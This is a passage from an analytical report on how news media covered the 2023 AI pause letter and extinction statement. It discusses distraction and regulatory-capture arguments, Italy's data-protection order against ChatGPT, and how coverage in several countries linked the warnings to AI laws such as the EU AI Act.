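| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every hundred people moving up by one point. The headlines therefore made readers somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not generally make them less worried about immediate harm. Participants in all groups thought that immediate harm was more likely than existential harm and that AI was more capable of causing it.

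Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports distraction. This result needs some caution because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and about three of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for the number of tests, the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The effect disappeared in Study 3, where the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large fall among American readers is unlikely.

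But Study 3 had no British participants, while half of those in Study 2 were British. The article reports Study 2's results for both countries together, so they can't show whether the fall came from British readers. To compare countries, repeating Study 3 in Britain would be more useful than another American experiment, and running it in Germany or Spain would be better still.

These experiments measured only readers' immediate reactions to a few headlines. They can't show why anyone signed, because a company could try to distract the public and fail, and an honest scientist could distract it by accident. The accusation in *El País* was also about politicians, who have limited time to debate laws, rather than readers, who can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the experiments weigh against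 distraction of individuals but leave open whether existential risk affects funding, institutions' agendas and regulators' attention.

Newspapers also have limited space, but a rough check of the Spanish figures shows no sign that coverage of threats to humanity displaced coverage of jobs, privacy and discrimination. In the three months when mentions of threats to humanity peaked (April, May and November 2023), the six outlets mentioned other AI risks 15.7 times per 100 AI articles, compared with 14.0 in the other nine months. Events such as the British government's AI summit may have hidden some displacement by increasing talk of every kind of risk.

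Hendrycks, whose organisation published the extinction statement, responded to the charge by telling PopSci that it would be reckless to prioritise present harms exclusively, and also reckless to ignore them. This is a reasonable answer to critics who say that society can't address both present harms and extinction risk, but not to those who think that politicians will in practice deal with only one of them.

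### The capture charge after 2023

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Critics say large AI companies can do this through rules that impose the same fixed cost on every developer. If every developer had to pay $5 million for a safety audit, the audit would take 0.5% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $1 billion, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million. The large laboratory would benefit despite the expense, because the rule would drive out a competitor.

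This can happen without anyone intending it, so an opponent can attack a rule without attacking anyone's motives. In autumn 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, called licences for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. Tegmark argued that regulation would restrain large companies. In remarks to the *Guardian* reproduced on Slashdot, he said it was needed to stop "a handful of AI corporations" from endangering everyone's future.

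On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the extinction statement. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration on many matters, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

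Two days later, Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) questioned the motives of both sides. It asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, given that he and other White House advisers came from wealthy technology circles, and whether Anthropic was, since it expressed fear about AI while raising and spending billions on it. Few of the 2023 articles examined the interests of both the accusers and the signatories.

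Sacks repeated the charge in 2026 but did not always claim to know the motive. In March, MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, reported that he said Anthropic might be acting out of ideology rather than to shut out competitors. If so, Amodei's fear is sincere, and the dispute is about whether the rules are any good.

The charge came back in December, after Amodei published detailed legislative proposals on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside laboratories, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. Sacks objected that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

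This version is easier to test than the 2023 version, because the extinction statement contained no rules whose costs anyone could calculate. If the law exempted small models, much of Sacks's objection would no longer apply. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and remove the safeguards from, so an exemption could leave part of the danger.

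The proposed wait is harder to explain as capture, since it would delay Anthropic's own next model. Amodei also wrote that the company had recently delayed training a model by six weeks. A delay that sets a company back is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, which requires no sacrifice. But a company near the front might accept a wait that applied equally to its closest rivals, because it would keep its place. It would be much harder to attribute a delay to self-interest if Anthropic kept to it while its rivals carried on.

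## How reports tied the two texts to laws at home

Both warnings came from American organisations, so editors elsewhere had to show readers why a foreign text mattered to them. Researchers call this domestication, which means tying a foreign event to people, laws or interests at home. Newsreel's *Domestication (of foreign news)*, part of a training project for journalists, describes three methods: quoting people from the reader's own country, mentioning events there, and explaining what the foreign event means for national interests. *La Repubblica* used the first method when it interviewed an Italian who had signed the pause letter.

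Taradai (2014) traces the term to work by Gurevitch and colleagues in 1991. In *Localizing the global*, Clausen used it to study Japanese television news. An editor at the broadcaster NHK told Clausen that the process of making foreign news was "completely the same in every country". Even if that is true, the results can differ because journalists add different things to the same material.

They also add different amounts. *To foreignize or to domesticate* (2025) compares French and Dutch newspaper articles about four foreign events, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Donald Trump's political rise, and distinguishes four degrees of domestication. Applied to the pause letter, they could look like this:

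| How journalists treat the event | Example for the pause letter |
|---|---|
| An entirely foreign affair | An agency report that quotes only Americans |
| Foreign politics involving people from home | An interview with a local signatory |
| Domestic politics | An article about what the letter means for a bill at home |
| A personal disruption | A translator's column about whether to change careers |

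The French newspapers more often treated the events as foreign politics involving French people, while the Dutch ones more often treated them as domestic politics or a personal disruption. Newspapers in different countries can therefore differ in how they relate foreign news to their own country, even when none of those countries has a relevant law.

When journalists did connect one of the 2023 warnings to a law, they could present the warning as support for the law, as evidence that the law was inadequate, or as irrelevant because politicians were already acting. A researcher who records only that an article mentions a law would miss these differences.

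### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, one day after the pause letter became news, Italy's data protection authority, usually known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued the order alone under an urgent procedure, and the full panel ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

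The Garante's reasons concerned data protection, not extinction. Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* reproduces them in English: OpenAI did not inform people whose data it collected, it appeared to have no legal basis for using the data to train its models, and ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. The Garante also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Garante believed OpenAI had infringed five articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. They cover the principles and lawfulness of data processing, children's consent, information for the people affected, and privacy by design.

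News coverage of a software fault helped to cause the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the final decision in the case, traces the inquiry to press reports about a ChatGPT bug on 20 March that had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Agostino Ghiglia, a member of the Garante's panel, told Reuters reporters Pollina and Mukherjee that the members had explored ChatGPT themselves and realised that it broke privacy rules. He said they acted quickly because new laws on AI were years away. Both accounts can be true, and neither mentions the pause letter.

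The order and the letter also asked for different things:

| | Pause letter | Garante's order |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | All AI laboratories | OpenAI |
| What should stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Processing the data of people in Italy |
| Products already on sale | Not affected | Affected |
| Duration | At least six months | Until OpenAI met the conditions |

OpenAI could have obeyed the order while training a much stronger model, or joined the pause while keeping ChatGPT available in Rome.

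On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions. Among other things, OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use, correct or delete false information about them, and ask users for their age. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, a statement from 12 April, explains that the order would no longer be urgent once it had done so. The Fix's *Why ChatGPT is back in Italy and what its return tells us* reported that ChatGPT reopened in Italy on 28 April.

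The ninth condition required OpenAI to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online by 15 May. Some mentions of ChatGPT in Italian media that month may therefore have been notices that the Garante had ordered, and a researcher counting media coverage should exclude them.

The Garante's case against OpenAI hardly changed over the next twenty months. In December 2024, it announced that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach, trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, not been transparent, and not checked users' ages (Garante Privacy, 2024).

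### What Italian newsrooms made of the timing

Several Italian newsrooms presented the order blocking ChatGPT as a privacy story from the start. The news agency ANSA opened its English report, *Privacy watchdog blocks ChatGPT for illegal data harvesting* (2023), with the charge that the chatbot illegally harvested Italians' data. Another agency, AGI, began *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) with the demand by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that ChatGPT respect privacy rules, then described the data breach. In *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (2023), the local site VareseNews introduced the authority's statement and then reprinted it. The business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore* named data collection and missing age checks below its headline. Its English version, *Artificial Intelligence, Italian Data Protection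 Authority blocks ChatGPT* (2023), carries a note that the newspaper translated it with ChatGPT.

Other outlets connected the order to the pause letter to varying degrees. Blitz Quotidiano linked them only by timing, reporting that the Garante had acted "proprio nei giorni" (in the very days) when many experts were raising the alarm. The timing was accurate, and the site then gave the privacy grounds for the order, but readers could easily infer that the alarm had prompted it.

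The Sardinian site YouTG went further in *Privacy ChatGPT bloccata in Italia raccolta illecita di dati personali*, saying that the order followed warnings from the European Commission, Europol and a group of scientists and entrepreneurs, "Elon Musk su tutti" (Elon Musk above all), and showed that Italian institutions now recognised the risks too. YouTG thus presented the Garante as the latest member of a movement, although the Garante was worried about personal data and many of the letter's signatories about future systems. Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*, welcomed the order as timely and cited the letter as evidence that the Garante was not alone in its concern.

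The strongest version appeared in the newspaper *Il Foglio* on 1 April. In *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, Scudiero (2023) wrote that nobody would have imagined such agreement between Musk and Stanzione, and that the Garante had in effect adopted the letter's request for a moratorium. The comparison above shows that this misstates what each side wanted. But Scudiero then explained the privacy grounds accurately and added that ChatGPT would have clashed with European data law sooner or later, whatever Musk did.

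Scudiero also argued that the Garante had reminded the public that Europe already regulated AI through its data protection law. The letter's signatories had not drawn this conclusion and had asked for new regulators and rules. The argument supported the existing law and made their request look less urgent. A program that searched for articles mentioning both Musk and the Garante would group this argument with YouTG's simpler one.

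The jurist Vitalba Azzollini (2023) corrected a different misunderstanding in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*. Some people claimed that the Garante, the government's privacy watchdog, had blocked ChatGPT. In fact it had temporarily limited the processing of data, and OpenAI itself shut out Italian users in response. The mistake was somewhat excusable for journalists, since the Garante's own statement began with the words "Stop a ChatGPT". That wording also made the order sound more like the pause letter than it was. Italians could read about the order on Friday, two days after they could read that experts wanted AI laboratories to stop.

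ISACA, an international association for information technology professionals, later published *AI Systems Training Pause Sought* by two Italian data protection practitioners, Beatrice Nepoti and Cristiano Passerini. They wrote that nobody could draw a cause-and-effect link between the letter and the Garante's order, and that doing so would not help to explain the Italian approach. They still thought that the Garante's concerns gave the request for a moratorium "a more solid basis".

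### The Italian order in other countries

Journalists outside Italy could cite the order as an example of a government already acting on AI. Italianismo, a Brazilian site about Italy, reported the ban and the pause letter together, along with experts' calls for new rules because of AI's effects on jobs, education and national security. The site used the ban to make the letter relevant to readers in Brazil who care about Italy, so the "home" in a domesticated story need not be the country where its readers live.

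In Spain, *El Mundo* published a three-page feature on 4 April that covered Italy's order, the letter and the EU's AI Act, a bill the European Commission had proposed in 2021, together. Terrasa (2023), in *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, reported correctly that Italy had acted on data protection grounds. The subheading nevertheless presented both the order and the letter as feeding fear of AI. The headline quoted a source who said slowing development was not the solution.

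That source was José Ignacio Latorre, who wrote a book on ethics for machines. He shared the concern that technology was arriving in a society whose legal system was unprepared, but he wanted politicians to make laws faster, not researchers to stop. Cristina Urdiales, a robotics researcher at the University of Málaga, complained that AI systems had no certification label, even though bananas from the Canary Islands did. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher at the University of Vienna, told Terrasa in a separate interview that a moratorium made no sense and that the signatories were part of the problem. He wanted solid regulation and independent audits instead.

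These three considered the law a better answer than the pause. But Terrasa also reported that the EU bill was still pending after two years of debate and that there was almost no regulation. The feature therefore supported the idea of an AI law while presenting the EU's bill as too slow. It also raised alarm by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who wanted to shut down AI development entirely because he expected a sufficiently powerful system to kill everyone on Earth.

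The feature connected the letter to Spain most effectively through fake images of politicians rather than through law. *El Mundo* asked a group of satirists to use AI to make images of Spanish politicians in impossible situations, including Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez laughing in a bar with his main opponent. The group worked for 48 hours and produced about 600 images to get three good ones, and the newspaper put one of them on its front page. The images gave readers an example from Spanish politics of the letter's first question, about machines flooding the public with propaganda.

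### The AI Act votes

Some members of the European Parliament themselves tied the pause letter to their own work. In April, Khushi of Reuters reported that legislators agreed with the letter that powerful AI needed political attention, and that they wanted the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and President Biden to convene a global summit. The two-sentence report first refers to "legislators" but then attributes the request for a summit to "the EU Parliament", so a reader could mistake an open letter from a group of politicians for a decision of the whole institution.

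Fox News linked the same appeal to the unfinished AI Act and reported that the committees in charge had postponed a vote because ChatGPT had disrupted their plans. Its American audience learned that Europe was close to a law but struggling to keep it up to date.

The committees voted in May, with 84 in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* lists the main changes, including bans on some biometric surveillance and special rules for models like GPT. Euronews' *The EU's AI Act* introduced the bill through fears of fake news and manipulated public opinion. The extinction statement did not exist yet, but the pause letter was six weeks old, and Euronews could have opened with the letter's warning about losing control of civilisation instead.

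On 14 June, two weeks after the extinction statement, the full European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). *EU lawmakers vote for tougher AI rules*, a Reuters report by Foo, Meijers and Mukherjee, mentioned the warnings by Musk, Altman and others, then quoted Brando Benifei, one of the politicians steering the bill, who said big technology companies were "sounding the alarm over their own creations" while Europe had proposed "a concrete response to the risks AI is starting to pose".

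Benifei used the warnings to support the law and to make the executives look ineffective. But the changes Foo and colleagues described concern surveillance, copyright and the labelling of AI-generated content. A rule that makes companies disclose copyrighted training material would do little to reassure someone who feared extinction. The quotation connects the warnings to the bill only because "risks" can refer both to the dangers in the extinction statement and to those in the bill.

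Pakistan's *Express Tribune* published the same story, Reuters' *EU lawmakers vote for tougher AI rules* (2023), and moved the warnings into the subheading. Reuters had attributed them to scientists and company executives, but the subheading mentions only executives. Pakistan had no vote on the AI Act, so the paper's readers saw the warnings connected to the law because it ran agency copy, not because an editor wanted to tie the story to a law at home.

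At the end of June, companies including Renault and Meta signed an open letter against the AI Act. The Lincoln Daily News compared it with earlier letters that had called for regulation and warned of the "risk of extinction from AI". It noted that Hinton and Bengio had signed earlier warnings, while Yann LeCun signed the new letter. The report thus presented the two 2023 warnings as one side of a dispute about a European law, although neither text mentions the law and many signatories might not have supported it. By contrast, Cédric O had earlier used the pause letter to suggest that the EU pause its own legislation.

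The protest also gave editors local names to report, such as the Spanish telecoms company Cellnex, the French software company Mirakl and the German bank Berenberg. The names on the extinction statement were mostly American, British and Canadian. In continental Europe, the argument against regulation may therefore have been easier to present as a local story than the extinction warning.

### Britain, the United States and Germany

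The British government's white paper of 29 March relied on existing regulators rather than a new AI law. By June, according to a Newsio report, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was promoting Britain as the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation and preparing a global summit. The extinction statement appeared between the white paper and Sunak's pitch and may have influenced him, but so may Hinton's resignation from Google and Altman's Senate testimony. For British journalists, the summit made extinction a matter of government policy rather than an American warning. The Newsio report presents the summit as part of a competition between countries to lead on regulation.

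In the United States, journalists linked both warnings to the federal government. At a White House briefing in the week of the pause letter, a Fox News reporter asked what the president was doing about existential risk from AI. Kevin Roose's *New York Times* report on the extinction statement linked it to the Senate hearing of 16 May. Because Congress had no comprehensive AI law close to a vote, both raised the question of whether the government was doing enough.

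Journalists seem not to have connected the pause letter to a long opinion on humans and machines that the German Ethics Council published on 20 March, nine days before the letter became news. Searches found no report that did so. Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz darf menschliche Entfaltung nicht vermindern* (2023) quotes the council's chair, Alena Buyx, who insisted that AI must not replace people. The letter's signatories asked about minds that might "replace us", so a German editor could easily have made the connection.

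The opinion would have made the letter seem less alarming. The council examined medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, and asked whether AI expands or reduces people's ability to act responsibly in each. It used "replace" to mean, for example, a hospital using software instead of a doctor, not the end of humanity. It also recommended judging AI by its specific uses, whereas the letter's signatories wanted to pause development based on how powerful a system was.

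In spring 2023, Rothe, a professor at a Munich film school, connected the pause letter, the Italian order and the AI Act in a single lecture, *Verbot von ChatGPT*. The slides list data protection and the protection of minors as Italy's reasons. Rothe then asks whether the EU should classify generative AI as high-risk, and weighs social responsibility against the danger of falling behind China and the United States.

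Searches found no report from China, Japan, India or Brazil that tied either text to rules at home. Japan held the G7 presidency in May, when the group's leaders called for "guardrails" on AI. *Progress on the EU AI Act*, a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, mentions that call and a talk by Max Tegmark about the letter, but as separate items.

### Extinction in a speech to the European Parliament

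In September 2023, von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite the speech as a sign that the idea of catastrophic AI is already influencing policy and narrowing later political choices. They also note that the European Commission appointed Bengio to chair a working group on rules for general-purpose AI in October 2024, and that the Center for AI Safety helped draft a California AI safety bill.

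The Californian bill is the best of these examples, because it would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm. The organisation behind the extinction statement, which proposed no policy, went on to back this detailed bill, though the governor rejected it. The speech is weaker evidence, because a politician can quote a warning without changing a law, and the Parliament had adopted its amendments to the AI Act three months earlier. The Commission also had other reasons to appoint Bengio, who is one of the world's best-known AI researchers.

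Bareis and colleagues offer these cases as background to a review of 81 academic papers about existential risk, and did not test how the statement affected policy or news coverage. They also believe that attention to speculative dangers harms the regulation of present ones, and this view may affect how they describe the statement's influence.

In May, reporters in Brussels had to connect an American statement to European politics themselves, but in September Europe's most senior official made the connection in the speech. A rise in mentions of extinction in European newspapers that month could therefore be ordinary reporting of the speech, which a researcher would have to separate from any lasting effect of the May statement.

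### Does a pending law make coverage calmer?

It seems reasonable to expect that journalists in a country with an AI bill will write more about practical questions, such as who should test a system, and less about the end of humanity. They have politicians to interview, clauses to explain and votes to report. These are two separate claims, because journalists can write more about practical questions without sounding less alarmed.

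Suppose a newspaper publishes 80 articles about AI, 8 of which warn of extinction. Parliament then starts to debate an AI law, and the newspaper publishes 20 more articles about the debate, one of which warns of extinction. The added coverage lowers the share of articles with such a warning from 10% to 9%, even though their number rises from 8 to 9.

The best evidence for calmer coverage comes from Spain. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez (2026), in *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, studied 306 items about the law that four Spanish news sites published between January 2020 and August 2024. They counted how many passages dealt with each kind of risk:

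| Subject | Passages |
|---|---|
| Privacy and data | 277 |
| Bias | 199 |
| Disinformation | 159 |
| Employment | 135 |
| Democracy and elections | 93 |
| Intellectual property | 64 |
| Mental harm | 52 |
| Existential and philosophical risk | 32 |

Existential and philosophical risk accounts for about 3% of these 1,011 entries. The privacy figure overstates risk because that category also includes the collection and sale of data in general. Without the privacy category, the existential share would still be only about 4%.

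But the researchers selected articles that mentioned the AI Act, a law largely about rights and safety in everyday uses of AI, so these articles would naturally discuss privacy and bias. They are like the 20 extra articles in the example above and cannot show what happened to the other 80. Many were also published before the two warnings, when few journalists were writing about extinction.

An Italian study includes ordinary AI articles and so gives a better idea of the whole. Spillare, Bonazzi and Degli Esposti (2024), in *AI Imaginaries and Narratives in the Italian Public Discourse*, compared 99 newspaper articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release with 435 from the six months after it:

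| Share of articles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing regulation | 10% | 20% |
| With an alarmist or sensational headline | 29% | 30% |

Italian coverage became more practical, but its headlines were no less alarming. The AI Act was pending in both periods, so it cannot by itself explain why discussion of regulation doubled. The Garante's order and ChatGPT itself are more likely causes. The sample is weak because *La Repubblica* and *Il Sole 24 Ore* supplied 58% of the articles. The study's counts of optimistic, frightening and balanced articles also don't add up to the totals it gives, although its figures for regulation and headlines do.

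Another Italian study suggests that a law does not necessarily make news coverage more practical. In *Media representation of AI in Italy*, Carrer and Chiusi (2026) examined 563 articles in four leading newspapers from May to August 2024, when the EU was completing the AI Act. They found almost no substantial debate about the law. Journalists and their sources often called for "rules" as though none existed, and mentioned the Act mainly as bureaucracy or an obstacle to innovation. They illustrated AI's benefits with real products but described its risks as distant possibilities, including "machine domination" over humanity.

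This is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true, and it happened when the law should have been most prominent. Carrer and Chiusi worked with the Hermes Center, a digital rights organisation that wants more attention to present harms, and their summary gives no percentages. They also have no period without a law for comparison, so coverage might have been even more speculative without the AI Act. Still, their study shows that a major law can pass without newspapers using it to explain what AI does.

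*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found that existential risk made up a larger share of "European" coverage than of North American coverage. This adds little to the evidence against a calming effect. North America had no bill comparable to the AI Act, but most of the European articles were British, and Britain had left the EU. Comparing British and Irish articles from the same collection would be a better test, because the two countries' newspapers have much in common but only Ireland was going to be subject to the Act. The collection probably contains about 500 Irish articles on AI's harms and 1,850 British ones, so a difference of less than about 3 percentage points could be chance.

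### The nearest policy story

Journalists may simply have used whatever policy story was available that week. In late March 2023, the EU's AI Act had been pending for almost two years, but the Garante's order was new, and several Italian newsrooms connected the order to the letter. American reporters had no comparable bill, so they cited a White House briefing and a Senate hearing. Terrasa cited the Italian order, the EU bill, a recent suicide in Belgium after conversations with a chatbot, and a fake picture of the Pope in a designer coat.

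Earlier German coverage fits this pattern. CAIS, the German research centre, analysed 4,968 articles about AI from 2018 to 2021 and found that events, including the Covid-19 pandemic and the publication of the AI Act proposal, strongly influenced how much journalists wrote and what they wrote about. The study ends before ChatGPT, but there is little reason to think that events influenced coverage less in 2023, when there were many more of them.

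The two explanations overlap because a pending law also produces events, such as committee votes, that give journalists a reason to write about regulation. A researcher could separate them by looking at periods with no votes or negotiations. Coverage should stay more practical during those periods if the bill itself changes how journalists think about AI, but return to its usual mixture if journalists only follow events. The researcher would also need to look at countries without a bill, since something else could change the mixture everywhere at once.

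In *The Politicization of the EU's AI Act*, Crum sets out a comparison of how newspapers in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland covered the law, and asks whether differences follow from the size of each country's AI industry or from its existing digital regulators. The comparison could help explain why one EU country debated the law more than another, but it cannot show how a pending law affects coverage, because the same law was pending in all four countries.
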